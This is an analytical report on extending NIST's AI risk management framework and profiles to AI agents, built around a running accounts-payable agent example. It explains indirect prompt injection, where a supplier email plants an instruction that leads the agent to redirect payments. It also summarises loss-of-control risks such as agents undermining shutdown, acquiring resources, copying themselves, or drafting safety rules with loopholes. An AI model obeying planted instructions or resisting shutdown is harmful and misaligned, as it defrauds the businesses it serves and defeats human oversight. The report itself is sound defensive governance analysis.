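# Extending NIST AI risk management profiles to AI agents

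## The NIST framework, its profiles and what an AI agent is

The AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) is a voluntary guide to managing the risks of artificial intelligence. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency for measurement and technical standards, released version 1.0 on 26 January 2023. Because the framework is general, NIST also writes profiles, which adapt it to one technology, sector or use. It published a profile for generative AI in July 2024. AI agents are systems that pursue a goal by taking actions through software tools. Two outside groups, the University of California, Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity and an industry association, the Cloud Security Alliance, proposed profiles for agents in early 2026. The main question about those proposals is whether their controls would work.

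The framework is for organisations that design, develop, deploy, evaluate or buy AI systems, so its users include both a vendor that builds a model and a bank that licenses it. AGORA's *NIST AI Risk Management Framework*, an entry in a catalogue of AI laws and policies, lists the private sector as the main audience. NIST drew up the text through public comment and workshops, and its *AI Risk Management Framework* page describes the framework as "intended for voluntary use". NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023), which contains the recommendations, states that its actions "do not constitute a checklist" and that some organisations may choose to apply only a selection. The framework sets no minimum, so a firm that adopts six of the recommended outcomes and ignores the rest is still within its terms. NIST is now revising version 1.0.

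### The four functions

The Core divides four functions (Govern, Map, Measure and Manage) into 19 categories, and those into 72 numbered subcategories. Each subcategory describes an outcome the organisation should achieve. Users mostly decide how to achieve it, though a companion Playbook, also voluntary, suggests actions.

Govern covers the organisation as a whole, including its policies, lines of responsibility and tolerance for risk. A typical subcategory, Govern 1.6, says "Mechanisms are in place to inventory AI systems" and adds that they are resourced according to the organisation's priorities. The inventory matters because a company cannot manage the risks of AI systems it has forgotten about.

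The other three functions apply to particular systems. Map establishes the context: what a system is for, whom it affects, what could go wrong, and whether to build or buy it at all. Under Map 3.5, "Processes for human oversight are defined, assessed, and documented", in line with the policies set under Govern. The organization should decide who monitors the system and how that person can intervene, preferably before the system goes live.

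Under the Measure function, NIST wants AI systems tested and tracked, using numerical or qualitative methods, before deployment and regularly afterwards. Measure 2.4 calls for the functionality and behaviour of a system and its components to be "monitored when in production". The Manage function covers allocating resources to the risks already identified, and response and recovery when something fails. Manage 2.4 calls for mechanisms and clear responsibilities to "supersede, disengage, or deactivate AI systems" that perform in ways inconsistent with their intended use.

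NIST expects most users to set up Govern first, then start on Map and continue to Measure or Manage, but it doesn't require this order. It also expects them to go back and forth between the functions as a system changes.

All four subcategories would apply equally well to a credit-scoring model, a medical image classifier or an AI agent, which is both a strength and a weakness. Measure 2.4 sets no frequency, and Manage 2.4 sets no time limit. Map 3.5 includes the word "assessed", so a written procedure alone should not satisfy it, but it sets no standard for what good oversight would achieve. A company could meet the wording with a monthly review of a system that acts every few seconds.

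### How a profile adapts a subcategory

Profiles supply some of the missing detail. In its generative AI profile, reproduced in Open Casebook's *Risk Assessment and Mitigation in AI Compliance*, NIST defines a profile as an implementation of the framework's functions, categories and subcategories "for a specific setting, application, or technology". The implementation depends on the user's requirements, risk tolerance and resources. A profile is cross-sectoral if it covers models or applications used in many industries, such as generative AI. A profile for agents would also be cross-sectoral, since hospitals and warehouses can run much the same kind of agent.

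NIST's next planned profile is for a sector. Sheh and Stanley (2026), in *Concept Note*, announced work on a profile for critical infrastructure, such as power and water systems, and their list of requirements makes it possible to see how an adaptation would go. Take Manage 2.4 again. In most offices, deactivating a faulty AI system means switching it off. In a plant where the system is helping to balance a load, switching it off abruptly may cause the accident that the operator was trying to prevent. Sheh and Stanley list "graceful degradation, and fail-safe operation" among the sector's needs, and one of their examples is an optimisation system that winds down in a visible way while alerting human supervisors. So a profile might keep the outcome in Manage 2.4 and add conditions to it: on a fault, control passes to a simple controller with predictable behaviour, a supervisor gets an alarm,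 and the operator rehearses the handover. (That wording is an illustration. NIST has published only the concept note.)

The adapted version is more demanding than the original and easier to test. An auditor can watch and time a handover, whereas it is hard to verify that "mechanisms are in place".

The concept note includes agents as one of eight examples. Sheh and Stanley mention agents that respond to cybersecurity incidents on their own, within tested and verified guardrails. But a sector profile starts from the sector's hazards, and an agent in an accounts department has few of the hazards of a power station, even though it is built the same way as the power station's agent.

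### The parts of an agent

NIST's framework has no separate definition of an agent. The nearest official one is in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, joint guidance published in October 2026 by NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the US cybersecurity agency (CISA). The definition covers systems that, "in service of a specified goal", take in information from their surroundings and act on those surroundings without step-by-step direction. The three agencies then break such a system into parts.

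An AI agent is built around at least one generative model, usually a large language model. By itself, the model only turns input text into output text. Ordinary software, which engineers call scaffolding, connects it to tools such as a web browser, a database, an email account or a payment system. A larger agent may also contain sub-agents, each with a narrower job, and more software to coordinate them.

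The scaffolding runs a loop. It sends the model the goal, a description of the available tools and a record of what has happened so far. The model's output names a tool and the inputs for it, such as a search tool and an order number to look up. The scaffolding runs the tool, adds the result to the record and sends everything back to the model. The loop ends when the model's output marks the task as finished, the software reaches a limit or a person stops it.

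Many agents also have memory, meaning stored notes that survive from one task to the next, but a system can be an agent without it. Osmond and Jego (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, a survey of how eleven regulatory and policy documents define agents, argue that a single model which plans and executes several steps already carries the distinctive risk, even if it has no sub-agents and retains nothing afterwards. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, reserves the term "agentic AI" for systems that coordinate several agents. Osmond and Jego think this leaves out many systems that deserve the name. The agencies' wording rightly leaves out memory and treats sub-agents as optional.

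A chatbot that only answers questions lacks the loop and the tools. It replies and stops, and nothing in the world changes until a person acts on the reply. Whether a system is an agent depends little on how capable its model is. Osmond and Jego say that a state-of-the-art model that only generates text has no agency at all, while a smaller, older model running in a loop with permission to write to a database has a good deal. Product names are a poor guide, because many chatbots can now search the web or run code, and while doing so they are agents by the agencies' definition.

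Osmond and Jego also conclude that the AI RMF itself is "structurally inadequate" for agents. NIST defines an AI system by its outputs, such as predictions, recommendations or decisions, and relies heavily on what it calls test, evaluation, verification and validation. Osmond and Jego argue that such testing compares a fixed output with a known right answer, whereas an agent may take a different route to its goal each time.

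The first half of this seems right. An agent can reach the correct final answer through a step that nobody would have permitted, and a test that checks only the answer will miss it. The conclusion is too strong, though. Measure 2.4 covers behaviour in production as well as outputs in a laboratory, and Measure 2.6 includes real-time monitoring, response times and the ability to "fail safely". Those outcomes are broad enough to include an agent's intermediate steps, but they don't indicate which steps to record or who should check them. A profile can fill that sort of gap without a new framework.

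### "AI" and "SI"

The agencies' October guidance calls these systems "SI agents", where "SI" stands for "super intelligence". The term comes from Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), which President Donald Trump signed on 29 September 2026. The order directs executive agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" and "AI" with "super intelligence" and "SI" in their letters, websites, reports and policy documents. The law firm Wiley explains in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"* (2026) that existing statutes, regulations and contracts keep their wording unless separately amended.

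The order gives "SI" the same scope as the existing statutory definition of AI, which is broad enough to include a spam filter. In the technology industry, "superintelligence" usually means a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities, but an "SI agent" in a federal document need not be especially capable. In *AI by any other name?*, the privacy lawyer Dickey expects the practical problem to be two vocabularies for the same systems, because contracts, state laws and company policies will still use "AI". Giella (2026) reported in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that agencies were mixing the terms in early December. By then, California's governor had ordered state agencies to keep using "artificial intelligence".

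NIST has only partly changed its terminology. Its topic page is now titled *Super intelligence*, but the first framework listed there is still called the AI Risk Management Framework. The NIST centre that tests commercial models and works on voluntary standards began as the US AI Safety Institute. In June 2025, NIST (2025) announced its conversion into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and by October 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Its page still has items under the previous name. CAISI and CAISSI are the same body, and "AI agent" below covers what federal documents now call an SI agent.

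### An accounts-payable agent

Companies might use an AI agent for accounts payable, the work of paying suppliers. At a manufacturer with a few hundred suppliers, for example, the agent could read suppliers' emails, match each invoice to a purchase order, edit a supplier's record when its address or bank account changes, and schedule the payment. It could send each invoice to a sub-agent, which would compare the names, quantities and totals with the order and return either a clean result or a list of discrepancies.

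For example, the agent might receive an email with an invoice for valves and a note that the supplier has changed banks. The agent finds the order and passes the invoice to the sub-agent, which reports no discrepancies. The agent then replaces the bank details in the supplier's record and schedules the payment for Friday. Each step is a separate turn of the loop, and each tool call changes what the model has to work with on the next turn. If an employee had pasted the same email into a chatbot that only answers, it would have given a paragraph of advice and left the supplier's record unchanged.

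The case also shows how little the framework's general wording may capture. Under Govern 1.6, the company could list this system in its inventory as "invoice assistant" and reasonably claim to have met the outcome, even though the entry wouldn't show that the assistant can redirect money. An agent profile could expand the same subcategory to include the tools the agent can call, the records it can alter, the account whose permissions it uses and the sub-agents it relies on.

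Better inventories would help, but they would not solve four problems. The first is delegated authority. The agent acts with the finance department's permissions and passes some of its work to a sub-agent, so it may be unclear on whose authority a given payment was made. The second is that errors compound. A misread order number can lead to a wrong match, then a wrong record, then a payment to the wrong firm. The third is interaction between agents. The supplier may have its own agent sending the invoices, and neither company has tested the two together. The fourth is oversight of long tasks. At the end of the month the agent may work through a thousand invoices overnight, and it has already scheduled the payments by the time the manager opens the log in the morning.

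## What the generative AI profile leaves uncovered

NIST's generative AI profile, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework: Generative Artificial Intelligence Profile* (AI 600-1, 2024), already applies to the accounts-payable agent because the agent is built around a generative model. In its draft agent profile of March 2026, the Cloud Security Alliance argues that neither this document nor the AI RMF on which it is based deals adequately with agents, and it lists four gaps in each. NIST's wording supports most of these eight complaints, but two are overstated, one about monitoring and one about the channels that carry instructions to agents.

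### Twelve risks and 212 suggested actions

The profile opens with a list of twelve risks that generative AI creates or worsens. Seven mainly concern what a model produces: information useful for chemical, biological or nuclear weapons; confabulation, meaning false statements presented with confidence; dangerous or hateful content; biased or overly uniform output; disinformation and other damage to "information integrity"; infringement of intellectual property; and obscene or abusive material. Two others are data privacy and environmental impacts.

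The remaining three matter most for agents. "Human-AI Configuration" covers people who rely too heavily on a system, distrust it without reason or become emotionally attached to it. "Information Security" covers attacks that use generative AI and attacks on it. "Value Chain and Component Integration" covers third-party models, datasets and software that an organisation cannot fully trace or vet.

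Most of the document consists of tables of suggested actions, one table per subcategory. For example, the fourth action under Manage 2.4, identified as MG-2.4-004, is to set and regularly review criteria for deactivating a system. NIST tags each action with the risks it addresses, in this case Information Security, and ends each table with the roles likely to be involved, such as deployment or oversight.

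The profile gives 212 actions under 49 of the framework's 72 subcategories. The other 23, which NIST left for possible later versions, include Map 3.5 on human oversight and Measure 2.4 on monitoring in production. Both still apply to generative AI, since NIST encourages organisations to use the whole framework alongside the profile, but the profile adds no detail on either.

The profile mentions AI agents once, in MS-2.7-001, which lists "autonomous agents" as a security threat between reverse engineering and model theft. It therefore treats agents as a danger to the organisation, not as a product the organisation might run. Neither the risk descriptions nor the actions use the word "autonomy". Tools get a little more attention. The passage on weapons mentions monitoring a system's access to data and tools, GV-6.1-009 includes "tools and APIs" (the interfaces through which programs call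 one another) in vendor vetting, and an appendix on incidents warns that plugins often have "inconsistent or insufficient access control". This is a real weakness of agents, but NIST raises it while discussing how to document incidents and attaches no action to it.

NIST acknowledged these limits. The working group behind the profile confined itself to governance, pre-deployment testing, incident disclosure and content provenance (records of where content came from). NIST also left out "speculative risks" of more advanced future systems and covered only risks that had evidence behind them in 2024. That was reasonable at the time, but by March 2026 Osmond and Jego could describe commercial products that browse the web, run code and send emails without step-by-step confirmation.

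### The gaps in the AI RMF

The Alliance is right that the AI RMF has no autonomy tiers. Osmond and Jego quote passages from the framework that describe AI systems as having "varying levels of autonomy" and arrangements between people and AI as running "from fully autonomous to fully manual", but nothing in it ties a position in that range to a level of control. Under Govern 1.3, the amount of risk management depends on the organisation's own risk tolerance. When NIST expanded Govern 1.3 for generative AI, it listed factors for sorting systems into risk tiers, including possible misuse, dependence on other IT systems and psychological effects on users. The list omits how much a system may do without approval, so an invoice assistant that drafts payments and one that sends them could end up in the same tier.

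Osmond and Jego would not want tiers anyway, because they think a system either runs in a loop with tools or produces a single output, with no degrees of autonomy between. They have a point about the loop, but two agents with identical loops can have very different permissions. If a company lets one agent pay invoices up to $500 and another pay invoices of any size, that is a difference of degree, and a risk management framework ought to account for it.

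The framework covers risks in an agent's tools but not risks from how the agent uses them. Map 4.1 covers the risks of a system's components, including third-party software, and Manage 3.1 calls for regular monitoring of third-party resources. The manufacturer could use these subcategories to ask who supplies its payment software and whether that software is secure. Neither subcategory distinguishes a tool that reads purchase orders from a tool that sends money. The payment software may work as its maker intended while the agent uses it to pay the wrong firm.

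The complaint about runtime monitoring is weaker, since Measure 2.4 and Measure 2.6 already cover much of it. Manage 4.1 adds plans for monitoring after deployment, including "appeal and override", incident response and recovery. Under Govern 1.5, the organisation decides how often to review its own risk management. These outcomes lack detail for agents, and the generative AI profile mostly does not supply it. MG-3.2-006 comes close by suggesting real-time monitoring that detects deviations and triggers "alerts for human intervention". An agent needs that mechanism, but NIST applies it to generated content and its provenance.

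The generative AI profile does not cover delegation at all. Govern 2.1 calls for clear roles among "individuals and teams throughout the organization", and Govern 3.2 calls for defined responsibilities in overseeing AI systems. The manufacturer could use both to record that the finance manager is responsible for the invoice agent. Neither subcategory covers which permissions the finance department gives the agent, or which of those the agent may pass on to its sub-agent.

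Permissions are involved in both the tool gap and the delegation gap, and they are probably the most serious omission. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) drew on more than 20 specialists from industry, government and civil society to rank work on AI security. Permission frameworks for agents' interactions came third for importance, while a general risk management framework for agents came tenth for importance but fourth for cost-effectiveness. The paper discloses that one of its authors co-founded a company that sells tools for overseeing agents, although the rankings came from the specialists.

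### The gaps in the generative AI profile

The profile concentrates on content. More than thirty of its 212 actions mention provenance, while only one mentions autonomous agents. Some actions that look general are also narrow. In MS-4.2-004, for example, NIST suggests recording cases in which people override a system's decisions. Such a record would be valuable for an agent, but its stated purpose is to find out whether the overrides related to content provenance.

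The Alliance also objects that the profile does not model what an AI system's actions cause. This is fair, because NIST's account of harm usually places a person between the system's output and the harm. In the section on confabulation, the danger arises when "users believe false content" and act on it, as when a doctor relies on a false summary of a patient's records. With the accounts-payable agent, nobody has to believe a wrong account number for it to cause harm, because the scaffolding passes the model's output straight to the payment tool.

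There are a few exceptions, each a one-line suggestion. GV-4.2-003 includes the effects of third-party plugins in the documentation of a system's impacts, MS-2.6-004 includes reviewing generated code for downstream risks, and MS-2.12-001 concerns the safety of physical environments. None of them involves listing the actions a system can take, working out what each would change and checking whether anyone could reverse it.

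The profile covers planning over many steps even less. NIST notes that a language model may give logical steps towards a wrong answer, but its concern is that the steps will mislead a reader. An agent's errors also compound from one step to the next. MS-4.2-002 is about evaluating performance in real-world scenarios, and a company could interpret it broadly enough to cover an agent's complete runs, from the first email to the last payment. But the company could also satisfy the wording by scoring single answers.

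The Alliance's list is least accurate on the channels that carry instructions to agents. NIST clearly describes indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker with no direct access to a system plants instructions in data that the system is likely to retrieve. It reports that researchers had already used the method to steal proprietary data and run malicious code. MS-2.7-007 includes prompt injection among the attacks that a red team, a group assigned to find a system's flaws, should try. MG-3.1-001 mentions filtering a system's inputs. The profile alone therefore gives the manufacturer good reason to test what happens when a supplier's email contains a hidden line about changing the bank details. But it has little on defence. It provides no method for verifying who sent an instruction, and no rule that text in an email never counts as one.

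### Applying the existing actions to the accounts-payable agent

Much of the profile is still useful to the manufacturer. Each action in this table has one of the three agent-relevant tags, and the last column illustrates how the company might apply it.

| Action | Risk tag | Use for the accounts-payable agent |
|---|---|---|
| GV-1.6-003 | Human-AI Configuration | Record in the inventory who oversees the agent and which version of which model it runs on |
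| MG-4.1-007 | Human-AI Configuration | Check that the staff who handle reported problems can judge the agent's work and escalate quickly |
| MS-2.7-007 | Information Security | Send the agent test invoices that contain planted instructions |
| MG-2.4-004 | Information Security | Decide in advance what would justify switching the agent off, such as a payment to an unverified account |
| GV-6.2-003 | Value Chain and Component Integration | Rehearse the response to a failure at the company that supplies the model |
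| MG-3.1-003 | Value Chain and Component Integration | Reassess a bought-in model if nobody has evaluated it for handling payments |

Other actions with the same tags apply poorly to agents. Under Human-AI Configuration, MS-2.5-004 covers tracking human images and mentions of feelings in a system's interface, which is irrelevant to software that processes invoices overnight. GV-3.2-003 includes criteria for the kinds of queries an application should refuse, but the dangerous input here is an ordinary-looking invoice that no user typed. The whole category also treats over-reliance as a matter of attitude, but a properly sceptical manager may still see the log too late to stop a payment.

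One Information Security measure, MS-2.7-004, could make a system seem more secure than it is. It includes the number of unauthorised access attempts as a sign of whether security is working. Suppose an instruction planted in an email leads the agent to redirect a payment. The agent uses the finance department's valid permissions, so every access is authorised and the count stays at zero.

The value-chain actions are mainly for components that an organisation gets from outside. If the manufacturer built its own sub-agent to compare invoices with orders, supplier vetting does not cover it. A supplier's agent does come from outside, but the manufacturer never bought it and so has no procurement process for it. MP-5.2-002 partly addresses this through regular engagement between an organisation and those responsible for the inputs to its system, but that seems unlikely to happen often with a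 few hundred suppliers.

GV-1.6-002 might make things worse, because it suggests that an organisation define any exemptions from its AI inventory for generative AI embedded in other software. If the agent arrived as a new feature of a finance package, the manufacturer could follow NIST's suggestion and exempt such features, and its inventory would then omit a system that can send money.

### Conflicting readings of the profile

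None of the profile's 212 actions is to track which tools a running system has authority to call. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Mostafavi, 2026), a survey of agent security, says the profile "mandates" this practice, which it calls "dynamic tool authorization tracking", but the profile is voluntary and all its actions are suggestions. GV-6.1-007 does include lists of approved technologies and service providers, but these control what an organisation buys, not what an agent does with a tool afterwards.

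Chhabra, Datta and colleagues (2025) write in *Agentic AI Security* that the profile defines two risks, "unverified tool access" and "autonomy-driven escalation". Neither is among the profile's twelve risks, and the profile doesn't define them elsewhere. It mentions escalation only when discussing attackers who "escalate privileges" after breaking into a system, or staff who escalate an incident to the people in charge of risk. Earlier in the survey, Chhabra and colleagues correctly write that adapting NIST's guidance to autonomous agents "remains a work in progress", which is hard to reconcile with their later claim.

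Mistakes like these could lead a company that relies on either survey to cite its use of AI 600-1 as evidence that it controls its agents' permissions, even though it could follow every suggestion in the document without controlling them.

Other readings are closer to the profile's text. *Responsibility Boundaries for Agentic Systems* (2026) lists several of the profile's risks and treats authorisation as a set of questions that such guidance raises for programmers: which agent had permission to act, which tool produced an effect, and which decision needed a human. In *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems*, a response to a NIST request for information, Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty (2026) scored 16 frameworks against 193 threats to multi-agent systems. They call the profile's coverage "governance-level", but they also report that no framework covers a majority of the threats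 in any of their nine categories, so NIST's profile is not unusual in leaving gaps. Their scores are best treated as rough, because they give the leading framework 65.3% coverage overall, which seems to conflict with that finding.

*The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar, 2026) matches a single list of risks to 18 frameworks, including AI 600-1, so that auditors can see which documents call for controlling a given risk. Seven sources, including the profile's Data Privacy section, cover leaks of personal data. The risks specific to agents correspond mainly to three newer sources: the Cloud Security Alliance's own draft, guidance from the software security group OWASP, and a set of AI controls called AIUC-1. The other frameworks have few matching entries for these risks.

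## The agent profiles that have been proposed

Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity tried to fill these gaps with a profile in February 2026, and the Cloud Security Alliance followed with a draft in March. Both profiles start from the AI RMF but attach their advice to it in different ways. Neither has official standing. NIST launched its own programme on agents in the same months, but by early December 2026 it had apparently neither issued nor announced an agent profile of the AI RMF.

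### The Berkeley profile

The *Agentic AI Risk-Management Standards Profile* (the Berkeley profile) is a 67-page document by Nada Madkour, Jessica Newman and four colleagues. Most of the details below come from a long account in PPC Land (2026), a news site that covers digital advertising. The Berkeley center's AI Security Initiative launched the profile at a webinar on 11 February. Bay Area Science's *Introducing the Agentic AI Risk Management Profile* (2026) lists panellists from the Centre for the Governance of AI, the Cooperative AI Foundation and the World Economic Forum.

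The profile's practices are recommendations, because a university research center cannot require companies to do anything. PPC Land nevertheless often writes that the profile "mandates" or "requires" a practice.

Madkour and colleagues recommend different actions for at least four groups. Model developers should build in defences suited to a system's autonomy, covering how it plans, reasons and uses tools. Vendors should disclose a workflow's risks and assess its security. Companies that buy agents should put safeguards into their contracts and have the seller disclose how autonomous the product is. End users should set clear objectives and review approval prompts.

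This division of labour suits the manufacturer with the accounts-payable agent. If it bought the agent, it can't retrain the model, but it can refuse a contract that doesn't specify what the agent may do without approval. Because the document is written for a wide audience, much of it covers things the manufacturer cannot do, and a buyer has to pick out the parts within its control. For instance, Madkour and colleagues recommend removing information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from training data, which only a model developer can do.

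The profile keeps NIST's four functions and adds agent guidance under the existing subcategories. Under Govern, organisations should write policies on what an agent may decide, which tools it may use and whether it may set its own sub-goals. Oversight should increase with the agent's autonomy, which Madkour and colleagues rate on a six-level scale. Under Measure, they want evaluators to test groups of agents together, since an agent that seems safe alone may contribute to harm when it works with others. Evaluators should also compare a group's results with those of single agents doing parts of the same task and, where figures exist, with people's results.

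The Map function contains the list of risks. PPC Land gives the number of risk groups as seven but describes six:

- discrimination and toxic content
- privacy and security
- misinformation
- malicious use
- human-computer interaction
- loss of control

Some of these names could have come from NIST's generative AI profile, but the harm comes about differently. In NIST's account of confabulation, a false statement misleads a reader. Madkour and colleagues also consider false outputs that another agent takes as input, spreading the error without involving a reader. For example, if the manufacturer's sub-agent wrongly reports that an invoice matches its order, the main agent pays the invoice.

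The Berkeley profile gives more extensive guidance on loss of control than on any other group of risks. The guidance covers agents that undermine attempts to shut them down, acquire resources or spread copies of themselves. One example is an agent that helps draft its own safety rules and subtly favours rules with loopholes. The case for including such risks is stronger now than in 2024, when NIST left "speculative risks" of more advanced systems out of its generative AI profile. In October 2026, NIST, NSA and CISA formally defined a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise its operator's controls. Their guidance is mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, though, so a company with an invoice assistant can reasonably give the subject less attention than it gets in the Berkeley profile.

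Madkour and colleagues acknowledge that people classify agents inconsistently, and that methods for measuring many of the risks are underdeveloped, particularly for deceptive behaviour and long-term harm. They also say that managing agents takes more resources than managing general-purpose AI, and that competition may lead some companies to spend too little on it. The measurement problem is the most serious limit on their advice, because a company can follow the advice to test for a risk and still learn little if no reliable test exists.

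### The CSA profile

The Cloud Security Alliance's *NIST AI RMF Agentic Profile* (the CSA profile) is a draft and, despite its title, not a NIST document. The Alliance adds subcategories with the prefix AG to fill the gaps it sees in NIST's documents.

The Berkeley profile puts its guidance on shutting down agents under subcategories that NIST already has. NIST's Manage 2.4 covers deactivating a system that behaves in unintended ways, and Govern 1.7 covers safely decommissioning systems an organisation no longer wants. According to PPC Land, the Berkeley profile has extensive guidance on both, including automatic shutdown when an agent accesses data outside its authorised scope, partial or complete shutdown depending on severity, and an investigation before anyone restarts the agent. A company that has already assigned someone to Manage 2.4 can give that person the additional guidance.

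In the Alliance's method, each outcome specific to agents has its own number. A shutdown requirement for agents would appear as an AG entry in addition to Manage 2.4, and the company would have to assign, track and report on it separately.

Each method has a weakness. Berkeley's adds guidance under NIST's existing labels, so two companies can both report that they meet Manage 2.4, one because it has an off switch and the other because it follows all of Berkeley's advice. A customer who sees only the label can't tell them apart. A separate AG entry makes the difference visible, but anyone who works only from NIST's 72 subcategories, such as an auditor or a customer with a standard questionnaire, won't recognize the AG numbers. NIST is also revising version 1.0 of the framework, and if it adds its own agent outcomes, companies that adopted the AG numbers will have to map them to NIST's.

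Berkeley's method is probably easier to start with for a company new to the framework. The Alliance's method is better for showing outsiders that the company has considered agents separately. A company can also put Berkeley's guidance under NIST's numbers and mark the agent-specific items in its own records.

The CSA profile also has a table that maps its contents to NIST's subcategories. Users should check each label in the table against the text of NIST's Core before copying it, because the numbers are easy to confuse. For example, Govern 1.6 covers the inventory of AI systems, while Govern 1.7 covers decommissioning them. A company that relied on a wrong label could file evidence of a complete inventory under decommissioning, and then believe it had a procedure for retiring agents when it had none. The simplest safeguard is to write NIST's wording next to the number in any risk register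 or contract.

### NIST's work on agents

NIST's own work began with security. In January 2026 CAISI, its centre for AI standards, published a request for information (a formal invitation to comment) on securing AI agents. The questions covered threats, security practices, how to assess an agent's security, how to limit and monitor the environment it runs in, and wider matters such as research and collaboration. *Securing AI Agent Systems* (Wallsten and Oh Lam, 2026) explains that NIST was more interested in risks from machine learning than in ordinary software defects. NIST's examples included indirect prompt injection, tampering with training data, and "specification gaming", in which a model meets its goal as written but in a way nobody wanted.

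On 17 February, while the request was still open, CAISI launched the AI Agent Standards Initiative. NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* explains the launch by saying that agents could already work for hours at a time, but their usefulness depended on connecting to outside systems and internal data. NIST expected a fragmented market and slow adoption if people lacked confidence in agents or if agents from different makers couldn't work together.

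The initiative has three pillars. The first is industry-led standards and US leadership in international standards bodies. NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) says that NIST will hold technical meetings, look for gaps in existing standards and write voluntary guidelines. The second is open-source protocols, the shared rules agents use to exchange messages with tools and each other. The National Science Foundation provides funding for them. The third is research on agent security and identity, including ways to verify which agent is acting and evaluations that let consumers compare products.

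NIST also planned listening sessions, starting in April, on what was holding back AI adoption in particular sectors, with a focus on agents. Their stated purpose was to shape projects that would "spur confident adoption". That is a reasonable aim for a standards agency, but it differs from the aim of the AI RMF, which includes deciding whether to deploy a system at all.

The announcement promised research, guidelines and "further deliverables" but did not mention a profile of the AI RMF. NIST's later work has not produced one either, as the table shows.

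| Date in 2026 | NIST's work | Connection to the AI RMF |
|---|---|---|
| January | Request for information on agent security | Asked whether the AI RMF and other documents needed extensions for agents |
| 17 February | AI Agent Standards Initiative | Named no profile of the AI RMF |
| 2 April (comments due) | Concept paper on agent identity and authorisation | Covered one part of agent risk |
| 7 April | Concept note on critical infrastructure | Announced an AI RMF profile for a sector, with agents as one example |
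| October | Incident guidance with the NSA and CISA | Built on NIST's cybersecurity documents |
| 27 October | Second post in a series on agent identity | Covered one part of agent risk |

*Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), posted in October, shows that the identity work was still active then. The incident guidance is the closest NIST has come to practical advice on running agents safely. Its ten voluntary practices range from preparation to public reporting, and NIST, NSA and CISA tie them to controls in the Cybersecurity Framework, NIST's separate guide to managing cybersecurity risk. NIST is also developing security control overlays for AI systems and a Cyber AI Profile, but the profile adapts the Cybersecurity Framework too.

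A company could therefore follow everything NIST has published on agents and get a good deal of help with security but very little with the rest of the AI RMF. Suppose the accounts-payable agent pays large suppliers promptly but keeps querying invoices from small ones whose paperwork is irregular. There has been no security breach, and the agent has stayed within its permissions. The Map and Measure functions would cover the problem, but NIST has not explained how to apply them to an agent.

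### The reported "AI Agent Interoperability Profile"

Some websites give a date for an official agent profile. Meta Intelligence, a site that gives businesses compliance advice, reports that NIST plans to release an "AI Agent Interoperability Profile" in the last quarter of 2026 and that companies will be able to get certified under it. The site cites no source for the date. Neither of NIST's February pages on the initiative mentions such a profile, and I found no other NIST page that does.

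Other details in the same article don't match NIST's pages either. Meta Intelligence lists the three pillars as interoperability, security, and testing and evaluation, which are not the pillars NIST announced. It says the initiative includes a four-level trust scale for agents, a five-level interoperability scale and a certification scheme, none of which is on NIST's pages. It also says that NIST "explicitly incorporates" two industry protocols, A2A and MCP, as baselines, but NIST's pages mention neither. It dates the generative AI profile to July 2025, which is a year too late.

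NIST may have mentioned a profile somewhere less prominent, such as at a meeting, but the claim appears alongside so many errors that it deserves little weight. A company that believes it might postpone work on its agents until the certification scheme arrives, or pay a vendor that advertises its product as ready for the scheme. Even if NIST did publish a profile under that name, it might deal mostly with whether agents can work together. Agents that exchange messages correctly can still agree on a payment that neither of their companies would have approved.

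### Comments on NIST's request for information

NIST received more than 80 substantive comments on agent security in March 2026. Wallsten and Oh Lam, who summarised them for the Technology Policy Institute, a Washington think tank, found that the most common position was to extend existing frameworks rather than build a new one. They name Amazon, Microsoft, Hitachi, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology and two trade associations among its supporters. They say "almost everyone" agreed, but give no tally.

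The main argument for extending NIST's profiles to agents is that security teams already know many of the controls agents need. The filers most often recommended least privilege, isolating the agent from other systems, and controls while it runs. Security teams have used versions of all three for decades. A company that already limits what each employee's account can do has the staff and software to limit an agent's account, and under a separate framework it would have to document the same work twice.

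Companies have also started to apply the AI RMF to agents without waiting for a profile. Microsoft's *NIST AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2026) compares the company's Agent Governance Toolkit with the framework, function by function. The comparison supports the filers' view that the four functions are broad enough for agents. It is weaker evidence that the framework is precise enough, because Microsoft assessed its own product and states that the result is neither a certification nor an outside audit.

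The filers also told NIST that agents are fundamentally different from chatbots and ordinary software because they combine unpredictable reasoning, delegated authority, persistent memory and many steps taken at machine speed. Boston Consulting Group said the security question moves from what a model can generate to what a system has permission to do. This position is compatible with the argument that the old frameworks will do, if the old processes still work once someone changes the definitions in them.

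Incident response is a good test of whether existing guidance can be extended to agents. Anthropic and Microsoft both told NIST that existing federal definitions of an incident don't fit an authorised agent that causes harm. People usually think of an incident as involving an intruder or a breach, but the accounts-payable agent can send money to the wrong firm using valid permissions. In their October guidance, NIST, NSA and CISA kept NIST's existing incident-response recommendations as a foundation and added a category called control incidents. So extension can work, but here it required a new definition as well as more detail under the old ones.

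The apparent consensus may be right, but there are two reasons to be careful with it. In its request, NIST listed its existing documents and asked whether they needed extensions for agents, which made "extend them" the natural answer. Many of the filers also sell security products or have built compliance programmes around those documents, so a new framework would cost them money.

Filers who supported extension in general did not necessarily support an agent profile of the AI RMF. They also wanted additions to the Cybersecurity Framework, to NIST's catalogue of security controls (SP 800-53) and to its guidance on secure software development (SP 800-218A). Some might be satisfied if NIST extended only these security documents, and most of its work so far has focused on them.

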